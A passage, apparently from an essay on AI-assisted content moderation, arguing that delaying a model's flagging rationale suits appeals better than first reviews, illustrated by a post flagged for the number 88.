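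There seems to be no comparable test with hate speech or memes. The method would also use up much of the time that explanations are supposed to save, since moderators have to decide twice whenever the rationale contradicts their first verdict. It also can't help moderators who don't know the reference, because their first verdict will be a guess.

Appeals are a better place than first reviews to try delaying the explanation. There are fewer of them, and the poster has often supplied information that the model did not have. The reviewer could look at the birthday photo and read about the marching band before learning that the post was flagged for the number 88.
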